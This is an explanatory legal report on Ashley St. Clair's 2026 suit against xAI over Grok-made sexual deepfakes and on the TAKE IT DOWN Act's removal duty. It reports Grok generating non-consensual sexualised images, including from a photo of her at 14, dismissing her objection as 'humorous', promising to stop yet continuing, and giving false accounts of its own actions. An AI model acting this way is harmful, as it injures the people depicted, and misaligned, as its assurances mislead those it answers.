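# Ashley St. Clair's deepfake removal complaints to xAI and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

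## Grok, the January 2026 lawsuit and the federal removal law

Ashley St. Clair, an American political commentator, sued Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, on 15 January 2026. She alleges that xAI's chatbot, Grok, turned ordinary photographs of her into realistic sexual images, and that the images stayed up on the social network X after she asked for their removal. These allegations are unproven. The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires many websites and apps to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. But Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, until 19 May 2026, four months after St. Clair sued.

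### Grok and its public replies

Grok answers written questions and can make or alter pictures. People can use it privately through its own website or app. They can also use it inside X, where it became available in December 2024, at first only to paying subscribers, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

Grok has its own account on X, and exchanges with it are public. A user who sees somebody's photo can tag @grok in a post and describe a change to it. Grok then makes the altered picture and posts it as a reply. The person in the photo has no say. A South Carolina woman who is a plaintiff in a separate California case says in court filings that she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had made a new image from it and posted it publicly.

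In the older pattern of abuse, someone obtains or fakes a picture elsewhere and uploads it. With Grok, the user only types a request, and the chatbot's own account posts the image publicly. This difference matters in deciding which company must remove the image and who can be liable for it.

### St. Clair and the order of events

St. Clair was 27 when she sued. The Associated Press reported that she describes herself as a writer and political strategist, lives in New York City and had a million followers on X. Nolan (2026) describes her in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* as a conservative influencer who dropped out of college in her early twenties and became known for right-wing causes. She and Musk have a son, who was 16 months old at the time of the suit. The family connection explains much of the publicity, but the legal questions would be the same for any other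 X user.

The main events fall within three weeks, with the removal duty arriving well after them:

- 29 December 2025: X presents its users with a feature for altering real photographs, by the dating of The Independent.
- 31 December 2025: Musk shares a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the explosion of interest in Grok's image editing to this post.
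- 8 January 2026: X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users. (The Independent gives 9 January.)
- 14 January 2026: X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing.
- 15 January 2026: St. Clair files her suit in a New York state court. On the same day xAI moves it to federal court and sues her in Texas.
- 19 May 2026: The removal duty takes effect, and the FTC (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, which is the US consumer protection agency, begins to enforce it.

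xAI owned X in January. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, KQED reported.

### How large the flood was

Most accounts repeat the figure that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. This is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) explains the method. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced in that period. An OpenAI model then scored each one on how likely it was to be sexualised, to look like a photograph and to show a minor. People checked the images that the model had flagged as probably showing a child.

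The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images would be sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000.

With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 65% is less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 cases, and sampling error alone puts it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The total depends far more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. The center counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear (including an ordinary bikini), or coated in fluid meant to look sexual.

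The method also did not test for consent. Some of the people depicted may well have asked for the images. *Defective by Design?* (Baldocchi, 2026) cites the view of Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, that the trend began with adult content creators who used Grok to make sexual images of themselves. The 3 million figure is a fair measure of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but the number of images that broke a law, or that a removal law would cover, is presumably much smaller.

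In the New York Times, Conger and colleagues made a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% were sexualised images of women, and applied that share to the more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January. The two estimates are compatible, since the center also counted men and children and covered two more days. In the nine days before Musk's bikini post, Grok had posted 311,762 images of every kind, so its total output rose about fourteenfold.

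Some of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others appeared to be everyday users. St. Clair was one of many targets, and others also objected. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to a sexualised image of herself on 5 January by demanding that it be deleted at once. According to KQED, all three X users among the California plaintiffs reported their images to X.

### What X restricted on 14 January

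*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the three measures in X's announcement. The Grok account would stop editing images of real people to show them in clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including paying subscribers. X would also block users from generating such images through Grok on X in places where the images are illegal. Only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account, a restriction X said would help it hold abusers to account.

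The measures had gaps from the start. Associated Press reporters who tried the tools the next morning found that free users could still edit images with a button on X, and on Grok's separate website and app (*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, 2026). A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. St. Clair told Nolan in late January that people were still making provocative images of her.

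All three measures applied only to images Grok had yet to make, so they did not help someone in her position get existing pictures taken down. On 15 January, the day after the announcement, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample (about 29 of 101) were still publicly accessible on X, The Star reported. X says it has zero tolerance for such images.

The company blames users. Oregon and Virginia sued over the images in November 2026, and Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes the cases as aimed at several of Musk's companies. The states allege, among other things, a failure to stop non-consensual nude images from spreading on X. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes the company's reply that the people responsible had deliberately violated the terms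 of service and worked around the safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them.

### The terms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a person, real or fabricated, shared without their consent. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording of a real person, made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. Many deepfakes, such as faked political speeches, are not NCII. Even a deepfake that is degrading and sexual in intent can fall outside a statute's definition of "intimate", which is a difficulty for some of the pictures St. Clair describes.

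Under notice-and-removal regulation, a platform's duty begins when someone notifies it of a particular image and asks for removal. The platform doesn't have to search for unlawful images in advance or judge every upload, so the people pictured have to find the images themselves. That burden grows when new images keep appearing, and St. Clair says users made more of them the more she spoke out.

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230) is the US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supplied. If a user posts a libel on X, the injured person can sue the user but generally cannot sue X. Baldocchi notes that, for this reason, suits over deepfakes have usually reached only the individual offenders. The law is less clear for Grok, because xAI's own software produced the pictures and it is arguable whether anyone else "supplied" them.

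"Complaint" can mean either a request that a platform take something down or the document that opens a lawsuit. St. Clair says she made removal requests both publicly and privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Her court complaint opened the case St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp., and her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg published an amended version on 23 January. A court complaint contains allegations, which the defendant may deny and the plaintiff must prove.

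### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 13 February 2025, the House followed on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The criminal part, which amends the Communications Act of 1934, took effect that day. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online, whether authentic or "digital forgeries", the Act's term for fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. For a forgery that shows an adult, prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the person did not consent to publication and that the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime. The removal part, section 3, gave platforms until 19 May 2026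 to set up a process for removal requests. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces this part, and in the week before the deadline its chairman wrote to remind 15 companies, including X, of it.

The Act's criminal provisions were in force throughout the flood of images, but they punish people who publish such images and set no deadline for platforms to remove them. The removal deadline took effect in May 2026, four months after St. Clair sued, so it came too late for her January suit. X must now answer requests from people in her situation, which makes her account a useful test of whether the removal duty would have reached what she describes if it had applied when she reported the images.

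## What St. Clair says she reported and how X and xAI answered

St. Clair complained in three ways. She objected to Grok in public replies on X, and the chatbot answered. She reported images to X, and its review process answered. Her lawyers also notified xAI before they went to court, and xAI's lawyers dealt with that complaint. These different channels affect what anyone can infer about what the companies knew. They also affect whether any of her reports would have met the Act's separate requirements for a valid request.

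Most of the detail comes from her posts on X and from her original complaint of 15 January, which The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI* quotes at some length. Reporters saw some of the posts and images themselves, but much of the rest relies on her account.

### Objections to Grok in public replies

St. Clair says that on or about 4 January she found a post in which Grok's account had altered a photo of her and two friends to put them in bikinis. (The Independent gives the year as 2025, evidently by mistake.) A user with a verified account had asked for the picture. She replied publicly to Grok that she did not consent to this or any other alteration of her image.

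St. Clair told NBC News that when she asked Grok to remove the post, it first called the post "humorous", according to The American Bazaar. She alleges that Grok later confirmed it would not use or alter her images without her explicit consent in "any future generations or responses", according to the complaint as quoted in TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. Baldocchi cites pages 2 and 3 of the complaint for what she says happened next.

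Users then found other photos of her, including one that showed her fully clothed at 14, and Grok edited that one too to put her in a bikini. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Baby Mama Alleges X Punishment Over Pervy AI Bot* quotes the exchange about it. St. Clair told Grok that it had already confirmed it would stop, and asked for the post's ID "for legal filing". Grok apologised and wrote, "I'll ensure no further such images are generated involving you," and she replied, "Remove the post."

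St. Clair had to ask repeatedly. Another Daily Beast article describes a thread in which she asked why Grok had answered every other post immediately but not the one about her childhood photo. Grok kept apologising and claimed that her case was under urgent review. The post stayed up for several days and later disappeared, but the article does not say who removed it.

This is the best-documented part of her account, because the exchanges took place in public and reporters quoted them. Fortune reviewed several of the images, including fakes of her (Nolan, *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she’s considering legal action*, 2026). The order of events matters most because her central claim is that Grok went on making images after it had promised to stop. Her reply about the childhood photo supports that order, because she referred to the earlier promise in it, well before she sued. She gave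 Nolan the same sequence on 5 January, adding that the images only became more explicit. The time stamps on the posts should show whether that sequence is correct.

St. Clair asked for Grok to stop making images of her and for the existing ones to be removed. Grok promised to stop, but answered the removal request with apologies. Even if Grok had kept its promise, the images already on X would have stayed there.

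### What a chatbot's promise can show

Grok writes its replies by predicting text that suits the conversation, so it can answer a complaint with an apology and an assurance without triggering any other action. For the promise to have any effect, xAI would have needed something like a list of people whose photos Grok must refuse to edit, and a way to recognise St. Clair when a stranger posted a new photo of her. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that xAI had built either.

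Jane Doe, the South Carolina woman suing xAI in California, alleges that the company failed to design Grok to delete its own posts at the request of the person shown. The allegation appears in paragraphs 101 and 121 of Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers filed on 23 January. If she is right, Grok could not have carried out the instruction "Remove the post", whatever it wrote in reply.

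Some of Grok's other answers give reason not to read much into what it writes. Doe says at paragraph 80 that when she complained to Grok about an altered image of herself, it replied that it had not made the image, had not posted any images since 1 January and could not generate or edit pictures at all. The Daily Beast reported that when a user asked Grok why X had penalised St. Clair's account, it cited "potential terms violations", among them her public accusations against Grok. Grok may simply have put together a plausible answer from what people were posting, and nothing indicates that it had access to X's actual reasons, so the answer is poor evidence of retaliation. For the same reason, Grok's promise is poor evidence that a person at xAI had decided to protect St. Clair.

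The promise better supports the narrower claim that her objection reached a system xAI runs and that the system generated a fitting reply. From about 4 January, her written refusal of consent was publicly visible beneath Grok's posts. xAI could have collected such replies and passed them to its staff. The company's internal records may show whether it did, and a court can order xAI to hand them over.

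According to People Daily's *Elon Musk’s baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok*, St. Clair's complaint alleges that both Grok and xAI had explicit knowledge. To show that xAI knew, she would need either evidence that an employee read her posts or a legal rule that treats a message to the company's chatbot as a message to the company.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. xAI put Grok on X to answer the public, and a user who reads "I'll ensure" can't tell that nobody at xAI has backed the promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The decision does not bind American courts, and it concerned a chatbot's advice to a customer, not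 a complaint made to a chatbot. The customer had also relied on the advice, while St. Clair seems to have soon stopped relying on Grok's promise, since she was demanding removal and talking of legal action within days.

News reports do not always distinguish Grok from X. The Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal says the platform made the promise, while the complaint attributes it to Grok. A written promise from X's staff would be much stronger evidence, but the quoted parts of the complaint do not mention one.

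### Reports to X

St. Clair says that she also reported "various images" to X and that the company emailed her to say it had found no violation. Much of the material then stayed publicly available on Grok's account for more than seven days.

The quoted passages do not give the dates or number of her reports, the images they covered, or the kind of violation she selected. She mentions one email and several images, so X may have reviewed all of them or only one. For now, her account is the only evidence of the email, but this should be among the easiest of her allegations to check because either side can produce the email.

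It is also unclear exactly how long the images stayed up. Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI* says they stayed up for "up to seven days" after St. Clair reported them. The complaint says "over seven days", but the quoted sentence does not make clear whether the count starts when Grok posted the images or when she reported them. She discovered the first image eleven days before the lawsuit, so "over seven" is possible on either reading. Checking the removal against a 48-hour deadline that runs from a request would require the time of the request.

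X removed some of the images. According to The American Bazaar, NBC News found many still online on the evening of Monday 5 January, but X had by then suspended some of the accounts that had requested them, and the images those accounts had requested were gone. This fits St. Clair's statement that "much" of the content remained. It is some evidence that X did not ignore the problem altogether, but it does not show that X was acting on her reports.

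A finding of no violation is hard to reconcile with X's stated policy of zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content (North State Journal, *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images*, 2026). A reviewer, human or automated, may have seen an adult in a bikini and not counted it as nudity. The reviewer may also not have realised that the picture was fake. Doe says at paragraph 76 that her image had no mark showing that Grok had made it.

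That explanation might apply to some of the adult images. It is much harder to accept for an image made from a photo of St. Clair at 14, if X knew her age in the photo. She told Grok that it had undressed her as a child, but the quoted passages do not show that she also told X's reviewers.

### The lawyers' notice and xAI's reply in court

Before filing suit, St. Clair's lawyers told xAI that she would seek a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that lasts until a judge can hear both sides. They told The Independent that New York law required this notice. Their description of it mentions the court application but no list of posts to delete. Because the notice went directly to the company, it is the strongest evidence among the three complaints that xAI knew of her objections.

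xAI responded with a lawsuit of its own. It sued her in Texas on 15 January, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. Her lawyers call that suit pre-emptive. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, reports that xAI had also updated its terms the day after she gave notice.

xAI then turned her objections to Grok against her. It argued that she had accepted its terms when she prompted Grok to delete the images, and Barry Murphy, an employee on X's safety team, supplied a sworn statement in support. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, answered that her client had acted under duress. One of the posts in question read "REMOVE IT!!!", and St. Clair alleged that asking Grok was the only way for users to get an image removed quickly. Goldberg added that users could have made the images even if St. Clair had never touched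 an xAI product.

It would be odd for xAI to say that a plea to Grok is enough to form a contract with the company but not enough to inform it of the image. The two claims are just about compatible, because people often accept terms by using an automated system that nobody is watching, while knowledge of a particular image normally means that somebody saw it or heard about it. xAI's argument does put St. Clair's removal demands into the court record, with the help of X's own safety staff, but it does not show when those staff first saw them.

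In April, in a dispute over where to sue, St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's case as "jurisdictional bullying", Curley reported in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says* (2026). In August, xAI asked the court to let the case proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. These arguments about venue don't establish what X did with her reports.

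xAI has tried to move the California case to Texas as well. There it relied on ordinary clicks, not pleas to Grok: the three plaintiffs who use X had pressed a "Got it" button on a notice of new terms, KQED reported. In late September the judge refused to transfer or pause that case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### The alleged retaliation

St. Clair says X punished her account after she objected. The Daily Beast published some of her posts about it, apparently from 8 January, but her complaint is the only source for several of the alleged penalties.

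| Measure | What she alleges | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | X put warnings for sexual, violent or hateful content on her replies to Grok while the images stayed up | Her complaint |
| Reduced reach | X "deboosted" her account, so that fewer people saw her posts | Her complaint |
| Premium and verification | X cancelled the paid subscription that she had bought for a year in August, and removed her checkmark | Her complaint and her post at the time |
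| Income | X stopped her earnings from the platform | Her complaint and a screenshot showing paused revenue |
| Ban on resubscribing | She could not buy Premium again | Her complaint |

The screenshot is good evidence that she lost income, and her post at the time adds some support for her account of losing the subscription and checkmark. Neither shows X's reasons. The timing suggests a possible link to her complaints, since the losses came about four days after her first objection, in a week when she was criticising the company in the press. X apparently gave a different reason for at least part of the loss. She said the platform had found her ineligible because too few people were seeing her posts, but that she had more than triple the number required. Her account statistics would show whether she met the requirement.

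X allows some adult material behind warnings, so software may have added the warning labels because the thread contained a sexual image, without anyone singling her out. That would be consistent with the email reporting no violation, but the labels would not address her complaint, which was about consent.

St. Clair also counts the later images as retaliation. According to The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Baby Mama Sues Over His Chatbot’s Creepy Deepfakes of Her*, she accuses the company in her complaint of generating "multitudes more images of her" as she pleaded for it to stop. But the same article notes that users prompted all of the images. Without evidence that xAI encouraged those users, this looks more like a failure to stop other people's abuse than retaliation by the company.

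### What the companies and Musk told the public

On 3 January, a day before St. Clair says she found the first image, X's Safety account said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", Nolan reported. Musk has also stressed that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, according to People Daily.

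St. Clair was asking for the removal of posts on Grok's own account, and suspending the user who typed a request does not by itself take such a post down. The point about users is still partly fair, since a person typed each request and many of them surely knew that the woman in the photo had not agreed. Suspension is a real penalty for them. By 22 January X had not confirmed whether it had banned anyone since the outcry began, Belanger reported, although NBC News had found some suspended accounts.

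On 14 January Musk added that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal" and that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that it had made. His denial doesn't cover the altered childhood photo in St. Clair's public exchanges with Grok, which showed her in a bikini. It does conflict with her complaint, which also alleges naked images of her as a child. Reporters can't resolve the conflict by publishing the images, because that would be illegal.

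xAI had little to say to reporters. When Bloomberg Law asked about Doe's suit, the company sent an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies", as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* records. None of these public statements deals with the email that St. Clair says she received from X.

### Other people who reported images

Jane Doe's account is a useful comparison because she has no connection to Musk and had not publicly criticized his companies. She says she found the altered image on 3 January and began reporting it to X almost immediately. X refused to take it down (paragraph 79). She kept reporting it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day (paragraph 81). By then, more than a hundred people had viewed it, and she had lost about five hours of unpaid work trying to get it removed and warning people that it was fake.

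If both women are telling the truth, X's first answer to St. Clair was probably not personal, because X gave Doe, a stranger, much the same answer in the same week. That makes it less likely that X left St. Clair's pictures up to punish her, and more likely that its reporting process was failing people in general. Doe's experience also shows that X could remove a picture made by Grok after first declining to. It is unclear why this took three days in her case and allegedly more than seven in St. Clair's. St. Clair had many more images to report, and Doe may have been more persistent with the reporting tool.

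Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, another plaintiff, describes a different result. She says that when she reported images, X hid them only from her. If so, someone who reports an image could reasonably believe it was gone while everyone else could still open it. Her claim is also unproven, but anyone trying to establish how long an image stayed up can guard against this possibility by checking from a different account or while logged out, and saving a dated copy of the result.

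## Which sexual deepfakes the removal duty covers

St. Clair describes an email reporting that X had found no violation, presumably of its own rules. The Act has a different test, requiring removal only of an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person published without that person's consent. St. Clair has said publicly that she did not consent, so that part should be easy to establish. It is harder to say whether AI-generated pictures count and, if so, which of the ones she describes are intimate enough.

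### What makes an image "intimate"

Congress did not write a new definition in 2025. It borrowed one from a 2022 law that lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* (15 U.S.C. 6851). Under that definition, an image must show at least one of these things:

- the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple of an identifiable person
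- sexual fluids on an identifiable person's body, or coming from it
- an identifiable person engaging in sexually explicit conduct

The short list of body parts includes a bare breast only if the nipple is visible, and it does not include bare buttocks. It doesn't matter how humiliating the picture is or why someone made it.

The 2022 law takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from child-exploitation law (*Definitions for chapter*, 18 U.S.C. 2256). The conduct can be real or simulated, and includes intercourse, masturbation, bestiality, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. The cross-reference also includes a narrower list, under which simulated intercourse must be lascivious and must show someone's genitals, breast or pubic area. A platform might argue that the narrower list should govern AI images of adults, but that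 argument looks weak because Congress wrote the list for computer-generated images of minors.

The definition also contains a drafting error. In the printed statute, the words about sexually explicit conduct are a sub-item under sexual fluids. Read literally, the definition would cover sexual conduct only when fluids were visible, and the sentence would be ungrammatical. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana treated sexually explicit conduct as a separate category when it summarised the definition, which is surely what Congress meant. The *DEFIANCE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, would move the words to a separate item. Baldocchi notes that the Senate passed the bill unanimously two days before St. Clair sued and sent it to the House. If it became law, a court might still have to decide whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the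 2022 definition as it stood in 2025 or as later amended.

The removal duty does not cover an image made while someone was in public if she voluntarily displayed what it shows, as a woman sunbathing topless on a public beach might. This exception should not matter much for deepfakes. Even if St. Clair was in public when somebody took the original photo, she displayed her clothes, not the nudity that Grok allegedly added.

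### Identifiable people and convincing fakes

The U.S. Congress set two conditions for an "identifiable individual". The intimate picture must show at least part of the person, and her face or something else people could recognise her by, such as a unique birthmark, must appear with it. Grok allegedly edited real photos of St. Clair, so she should meet this test wherever her face was still visible.

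A "digital forgery" is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual made with AI, other software or any other technology, including by altering a real photo. A reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" must be unable to tell it from an authentic picture of that individual.

It is unclear how much of a picture's surroundings belongs to the "whole". Grok posted its pictures in reply to written requests, so anyone who read the thread would have known they were fake. If the thread counted, hardly any picture posted this way would be a digital forgery. The better reading is that only the picture counts, because the definition compares one visual depiction with another and because people can copy the picture and post it elsewhere without the thread.

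A smaller problem is that St. Clair's friends would know at once that some of the alleged edits were false. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Independent, users asked Grok to add tattoos to one picture of her or make her "morbidly obese". A stranger might not realize that such a picture was false, and a test based on a reasonable person probably does not assume that the viewer knows her.

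### The doubt about deepfakes

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), published the day after President Trump signed the Act, points out a possible gap in the removal duty. The criminal part of the Act creates separate offences for intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries (deepfakes), but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The report explains that courts generally presume that Congress uses a term consistently within an act and means different things by different terms. A court could therefore conclude that Congress left deepfakes out of the removal duty. X would then have no duty under the Act to remove any of Grok's pictures of St. Clair, however explicit.

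The definition borrowed from the 2022 law gives this argument some more support. A qualifying image must show, for example, the uncovered genitals "of an identifiable individual". A fake nude may show a real person's face, but the software has invented the body. The 2022 law does not mention fakes, and whether it applies to them is unsettled, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. Members of Congress have introduced bills to extend that law to AI images. A platform could argue that these bills would be unnecessary if the definition already covered such images.

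The opposing argument starts with the definition of a digital forgery, which is "any intimate visual depiction" created by technological means. A forgery is therefore one type of intimate visual depiction. If only authentic images could be intimate visual depictions, nothing could be a digital forgery, and Congress would have created offences that nobody could commit. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress put the word "authentic" in the headings of the offences about real images, which would have been unnecessary if every intimate visual depiction were authentic.

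In two other parts of the text, the U.S. Congress also used the general term "intimate visual depiction" for pictures that include fakes. It made an exception to the forgery offences for any "intimate visual depiction" that amounts to child pornography. It also provided that consent to the creation of an "intimate visual depiction" does not establish consent to its publication, and applied that rule to both real images and forgeries.

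Congress also had a good reason to create separate offences for authentic images and forgeries. When an image of an adult is authentic, prosecutors must show that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone obtained or created it. That test makes little sense for a scene that never happened, so forgeries needed a different rule. The removal part of the Act has no privacy test and no obvious need for two terms. The Act's full name also refers to "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks", which suggests that the removal duty covers deepfakes.

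The case for including deepfakes is much stronger than the case for excluding them. But it might extend the duty to too many images, because only the definition of a digital forgery requires a fake to look real. If the general term covers AI images on its own, a platform might have to remove an explicit picture of a recognisable woman even when it is plainly a cartoon. A court worried about free speech could avoid that result by limiting the duty to authentic images and convincing fakes. St. Clair describes altered photographs, so she would probably not need the broader reading.

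### The FTC's position and the courts

The FTC treats sexual deepfakes as covered by the removal duty. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), published the day the duty took effect, the agency said people could get intimate images taken down whether "real or fake". Its guide for businesses says the Act covers digital forgeries, including images created or altered with AI. *The Take It Down Act*, the FTC chairman's letter to X and other platforms, contains the same passage.

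None of these documents mentions the doubt about the drafting or gives a legal argument. The FTC's view matters because the agency decides which platforms to pursue, but that view does not bind a court. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when an agency's reading is reasonable. A platform could therefore contest the FTC's position, though few would want to argue in public that the law lets them leave fake nudes online.

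No court appears to have ruled on the point. The Act's first conviction came in April 2026, when James Strahler II of Ohio pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, among other crimes, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). His case does not help much here because he was convicted under the criminal part, where Congress named forgeries expressly, and a guilty plea normally leaves the judge with no dispute about definitions to decide. In St. Clair's case, a New York federal judge refused in July to pause its transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026), but that ruling was not about the Act's definitions.

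### Nudity, fluids and poses

If the removal duty does cover deepfakes, the pictures St. Clair describes must still meet the definition. The answers below are provisional because the public descriptions are short and a few details of each picture could change the result.

| Alleged image | Relevant part of the definition | Would the removal duty cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated nudity | Uncovered body parts | Yes, if a listed part is visible |
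| St. Clair covered in semen | Sexual fluids | Yes, even if she is clothed |
| "Sexually explicit poses" | Sexually explicit conduct | Depends on the pose |
| Bikini made of floss | Uncovered body parts | Probably, depending on what the floss hides |
| Ordinary string bikini | None, unless the pose qualifies | Probably not |
| String bikini with swastikas | None, unless the pose qualifies | Probably not |

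The complaint alleges that Grok altered real photos to show St. Clair naked, Bloomberg Law reported. Most such pictures would qualify, but an arm, a piece of furniture or the camera angle can hide every body part the definition lists, even when the person is clearly naked. Fortune (2026) quotes St. Clair describing pictures "where it looks like I’m not wearing a top at all". Those would qualify only if a nipple was visible or they met another part of the definition. She also described a picture in which only a piece of floss covered her, so a listed body part was probably visible.

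The easiest pictures to classify are those of St. Clair covered in semen, which the complaint describes in a passage Baldocchi quotes. Sexual fluids on any part of the body are enough to bring a picture under the Act, whatever she is wearing. A user could try to get around this by asking for a similar-looking liquid, and the platform would then have to decide what the picture depicts.

St. Clair's lawyers describe "sexually explicit poses", which could cover much more than the similar statutory phrase "sexually explicit conduct". A pose that imitates intercourse or masturbation would probably qualify, since the conduct may be simulated. A merely suggestive pose would not qualify unless it amounts to lascivious exhibition of the genitals, pubic area or anus.

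### The bikini problem

An ordinary bikini covers every body part on the list, so a fake picture of a woman in one is not an intimate visual depiction unless it also shows sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. The first image St. Clair says she found showed her and two friends in bikinis, so the removal duty probably does not cover it, and X could refuse even a perfectly written request to remove it without breaking the Act.

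The same is probably true of the picture that put her in a string bikini covered with swastikas. The definition depends on what the picture shows of her body and what she is doing in it, so the swastikas don't affect whether the picture meets it, even though St. Clair is Jewish and they make the picture far more degrading.

There is a reasonable case for not extending the removal duty to every swimwear picture. A law that made platforms delete any such picture on request would cover beach snapshots and news photographs, and people would use it to remove pictures they disliked. It would also be easier to challenge under the First Amendment.

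But this reasoning fits real photos better than fakes. A woman photographed in a bikini usually chose to wear it. St. Clair objects that strangers used software to undress her, and that objection applies whether the result shows her in a bikini or naked. Congress used a definition from a law about disclosing intimate images, under which the amount of clothing left on matters more than whether someone removed the rest. It could have written a separate rule for pictures altered to remove someone's clothes without consent.

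Some bikini pictures might still qualify because of the pose. Congress applied the word "uncovered" to the list of body parts but not to "lascivious exhibition". In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that under child-exploitation law, an exhibition of the pubic area could be lascivious even when clothing covered it. By that reasoning, a picture that makes St. Clair's pubic area the focus of a sexual pose could qualify even though she is wearing a bikini.

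That is far from certain. In *United States v. Hillie* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the phrase more narrowly, as requiring a display that conveyed sexual desire or an inclination towards sexual activity. Both cases were about children, and a judge might not apply *Knox* to an adult in swimwear. X could also argue that the word "uncovered" would be largely pointless if another part of the definition included clothed bodies.

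See-through clothing is difficult because neither the Act nor the 2022 law defines "uncovered". A nipple visible through thin fabric is literally covered, but the fabric does little to protect the woman's privacy. A judge who looked to the law's purpose would probably include the picture, while one who kept to the word's ordinary meaning might not. Very small bikinis raise a similar question, because they can leave part of the pubic area showing and the definition doesn't say how much must show.

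A platform can remove an image without first resolving these doubts. The U.S. Congress protected platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith when its unlawful publication is apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. This makes it safer to remove a borderline image, but platforms still have no duty to remove images that fall outside the definition.

### The altered photo from when she was 14

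The removal duty uses the same definition for minors and adults, so the alleged bikini version of St. Clair's childhood photo raises the same difficulty as the adult bikini pictures. The duty would cover the nude versions she also alleges if they met that definition.

The Act's criminal part treats minors differently, with separate offences for publishing images of an identifiable individual "who is a minor", meaning someone under 18. St. Clair was an adult when the images appeared, so on a literal reading the offence for adults would apply even to a forgery made from her childhood photo.

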